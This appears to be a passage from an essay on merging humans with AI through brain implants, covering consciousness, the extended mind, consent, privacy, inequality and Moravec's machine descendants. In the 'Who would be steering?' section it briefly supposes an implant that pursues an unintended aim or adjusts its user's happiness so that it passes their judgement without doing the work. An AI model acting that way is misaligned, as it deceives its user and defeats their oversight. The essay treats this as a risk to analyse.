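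Schneider told TNW (2019) that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips would do no great harm. But she thinks nobody knows how much of the brain could be replaced before it became dangerous, and a limit of 15 per cent seems as arbitrary as one of 75.

Schneider has shown only that a customer can't rule out being killed by merging, not that merging kills anyone. How much this should count depends on what the customer has to lose. Suppose the chance of death is 10 per cent. Someone with 50 good years ahead loses five years on average, while someone with a month to live loses three days. Schneider says she might try some brain chips herself if she were dying of a brain tumour. But most of the people Musk wants to protect from AI aren't dying, and for them merging may be worse than the risk from AI.

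If chips can't support consciousness, there is also a limit on how far people can safely merge with machines. They would have to keep enough living brain to stay conscious, and the brain's slowness would hold back the combined system. Machines with no living brain tissue could still outthink them, so Schneider points out that the most intelligent beings on Earth might not be conscious. She suspects that tests can eventually show whether chips support consciousness, which is a good reason to wait for those tests before merging.

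### Otto's notebook

An older argument offers some reassurance. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) claim that tools outside the head can already be part of a mind. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, but turning it on screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

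Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he always has the notebook with him, relies on it and acts on what it contains.

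If "The Extended Mind" is right that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, people have been extending their minds since the invention of writing and have remained the same people. Otto, the paper's example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook, is much closer to merging with his tool than a driver who follows a phone's directions. The driver still has a separate opinion about the route, but Otto has no other memory to fall back on.

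This is a better answer to the fear of adding parts to a mind than to the fear of replacing them. Otto's notebook took over from a memory he had already lost and left the rest of his brain alone. Clark and Chalmers also allow that experience, which Schneider is afraid of losing, may depend only on what happens inside the head. The philosopher Brie Gertler objects that the mind and the self have the same boundary, so if the notebook were part of Otto's mind, it would also be part of Otto himself.

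In a less reassuring variation by Clark and Chalmers, Otto has a twin whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, so the twin believes it is there. It follows that anyone who changed 53rd Street to 51st in Otto's notebook overnight would change what he believes without touching his head, and he would have no way to notice until he reached the wrong street.

### Who would be steering?

A notebook can't edit itself, but the machine half of a merged person could. It might also do most of the thinking. Suppose that a merged person has 1,024 possible plans for the day, and that the machine narrows them to four before the person picks one. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The machine supplies

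log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits

and the person supplies log₂ 4, or 2. The machine has made four fifths of the choice, although the person had the last word.

This can be harmless. A good secretary also cuts a hundred letters down to a short list, which helps the employer if it contains the letters they would most want to see. But in *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) warn that a company could program a device to nudge users towards whatever suits the company or its business partners. A machine might also have picked up an unintended aim in training. In either case, the person would choose freely among four plans that all served the company, its partners or the machine's aim. Merging therefore requires alignment and can't replace it.

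Merging with a machine could even make alignment harder, because a device that writes signals into the brain can change what the person wants while the person is telling the machine what to do. Erler and Müller report military interest in using such devices to control soldiers' fear. People normally judge an assistant by whether they are happy with its work, so an assistant that can adjust their happiness can pass that test without doing the work.

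A merged person who felt in control might be mistaken. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes interviews with nine users of brain–computer interfaces. One woman at first said that she had moved the robotic arm, but later said that she had moved her arm. When a device got a command wrong, users tended to blame themselves for not concentrating. The paper also cites research suggesting that such devices can create an illusion of control. Nine people are a small sample, however, and it is good for someone with paralysis to feel that an arm is theirs.

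Someone could reduce the danger by keeping the machine's suggestions recognisably separate from their own thoughts, with a record that other people can inspect. The person could then question a suggestion, as the driver can question the phone. But this separation would remove some of the closeness that was supposed to make merging better than using a phone.

### Hackers, employers and suppliers

Someone who hacked a brain implant might read the user's intentions or issue commands, and the user couldn't put the implant aside like a hacked phone. Erler and Müller want security standards for these devices and legal liability for their makers, but they admit that some cases would still be hard to judge. If a passing angry thought triggers a robotic arm, for example, the recording will show that the command came from the user's brain, though the user may never have decided to act on the thought.

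Private thought is also at risk even if nobody hacks the device, because a machine has to receive a person's thoughts to help with them. Schneider told Horgan that without legal limits companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder, and that dictatorships would have the ultimate device for mind control. In a mild version of this, some Chinese schools have already tried a headband meant to measure pupils' attention, though critics doubt that it works. Even an unreliable device can do harm if a teacher punishes a child for daydreaming because of a wrong reading.

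In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Some scholars want to go further and create new "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy and psychological continuity. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argues that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. Under either approach, someone would have to enforce these rights against the companies that run the devices.

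Users also depend on those companies to keep the devices working. Zhao and Lin tell of a woman known as Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She lost it against her will and said that she had lost "a part of me". If a company stores someone's memories in its data centre and then raises its prices, that person can't leave as easily as they could switch phone companies. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors may not want to pay for the electricity to keep the data centre running.

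Patient R's case also raises a problem about consent. Before an operation, people often agree that doctors may remove the implant when the study ends, but they can't yet know what living with it will be like. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent is valid when people give it, but argue that it shouldn't settle the matter years later, when the device may feel like part of them. They want researchers to ask again at intervals, and to let people leave a study without giving up the implant. The problem now extends beyond research, because in March 2026 China became the first country to approve a brain implant of this kind for clinical use, a device that helps people with paralysis move their hands.

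Asking people again whether they want to keep an implant works well if it only reads signals. If a device can also change its user's wishes, it may be the reason the user says they are content. Doctors could ask with the device switched off, but a deeply merged person might then be unable to remember the arguments or follow the question. It is safest to ask early and often, while the person can still understand the choice without the machine's help.

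### Who could merge, and who could refuse?

Schneider fears that today's gap in access to computers could become a "digital divide of the mind". Torres is sure it will, arguing that the wealthy already separate themselves in gated communities and would never let the public join them in the cloud. Mobile phones are evidence against this forecast, since they began as luxuries for the rich and now belong to billions of people. Companies usually prefer to sell to a mass market. But brain surgery is harder to make affordable than a phone, and a few years' head start might be enough for the first merged people to set the rules for everyone else.

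Wide access would create a different problem. Suppose that two equally good candidates want the same job, and that an implant costing $50,000 would raise one candidate's chance of getting it from 50 per cent to 80. The implant is worth buying if the job is worth more than

$50,000 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $167,000

to the candidate. The other candidate can make the same calculation. If both buy the implant, each is back at 50 per cent and both are $50,000 poorer. Nobody has forced them, but neither could safely refuse. If the implants also made them better at the work, patients or customers would gain something, so the money wouldn't all go to waste.

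Soldiers might have even less choice, because they are expected to obey orders. Erler and Müller think civilian workers are less likely to face pressure to accept surgical implants for the foreseeable future. They expect pressure in civilian jobs to begin with devices that need no surgery.

Schneider (2019) argues in *The Future of the Mind* that individuals and their culture should decide the shape of the mind, rather than AI companies. But individuals and their culture can conflict. To protect people who refuse to merge with AI, a society would have to restrict what others may do, for instance by forbidding employers to ask for implants.

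### Children or replacements?

If merging continued long enough, there might be no biological people left. The roboticist Hans Moravec was content with such a future. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes and outgrow it. On this view, people have no reason to mourn the change.

Torres considers uploading a loss, whereas Moravec considers it a birth. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and would never age. They could swap memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between individuals disappeared. Torres concludes that they would be an entirely new species, "digital posthumans", and that merging in this sense would end humanity as it now exists.

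Altman's essay contrasted a successful merge with a future in which humanity is only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) If the merge ends with everyone uploaded, both futures contain digital minds and no human bodies. The futures differ only if the people who merged still exist in some sense. If Kurzweil is right that a person is a pattern, those people do still exist. But if a person is a living body, everyone has died, which the word "merge" obscures, and Altman's two futures are the same.

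Torres's picture of a single giant mind is speculative, since uploads could keep their memories private, and different people's brains store memories in different ways. Becoming a new species isn't obviously a loss, because our own ancestors did it. But Moravec's comparison of machines to children assumes that the machines would have feelings and care about some of the same things we do, as parents expect of their children. A machine that covered the Earth with strawberries on plates would also be humanity's descendant, as would one that wrote symphonies but had no conscious experience of them. Whether machine heirs would be a fitting continuation of humanity depends on whether they were conscious and what they valued, and descent from humans doesn't guarantee consciousness or any particular values.

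Even excellent descendants would not justify getting rid of the people who came before them. Having descendants doesn't normally require the earlier generation to die or to become like them. If some people chose to upload and the others could go on living as they were, Moravec could have the descendants he wants without the loss that concerns Torres. But machines powerful enough to take over the world would have to leave room in it for people who had declined to join them.
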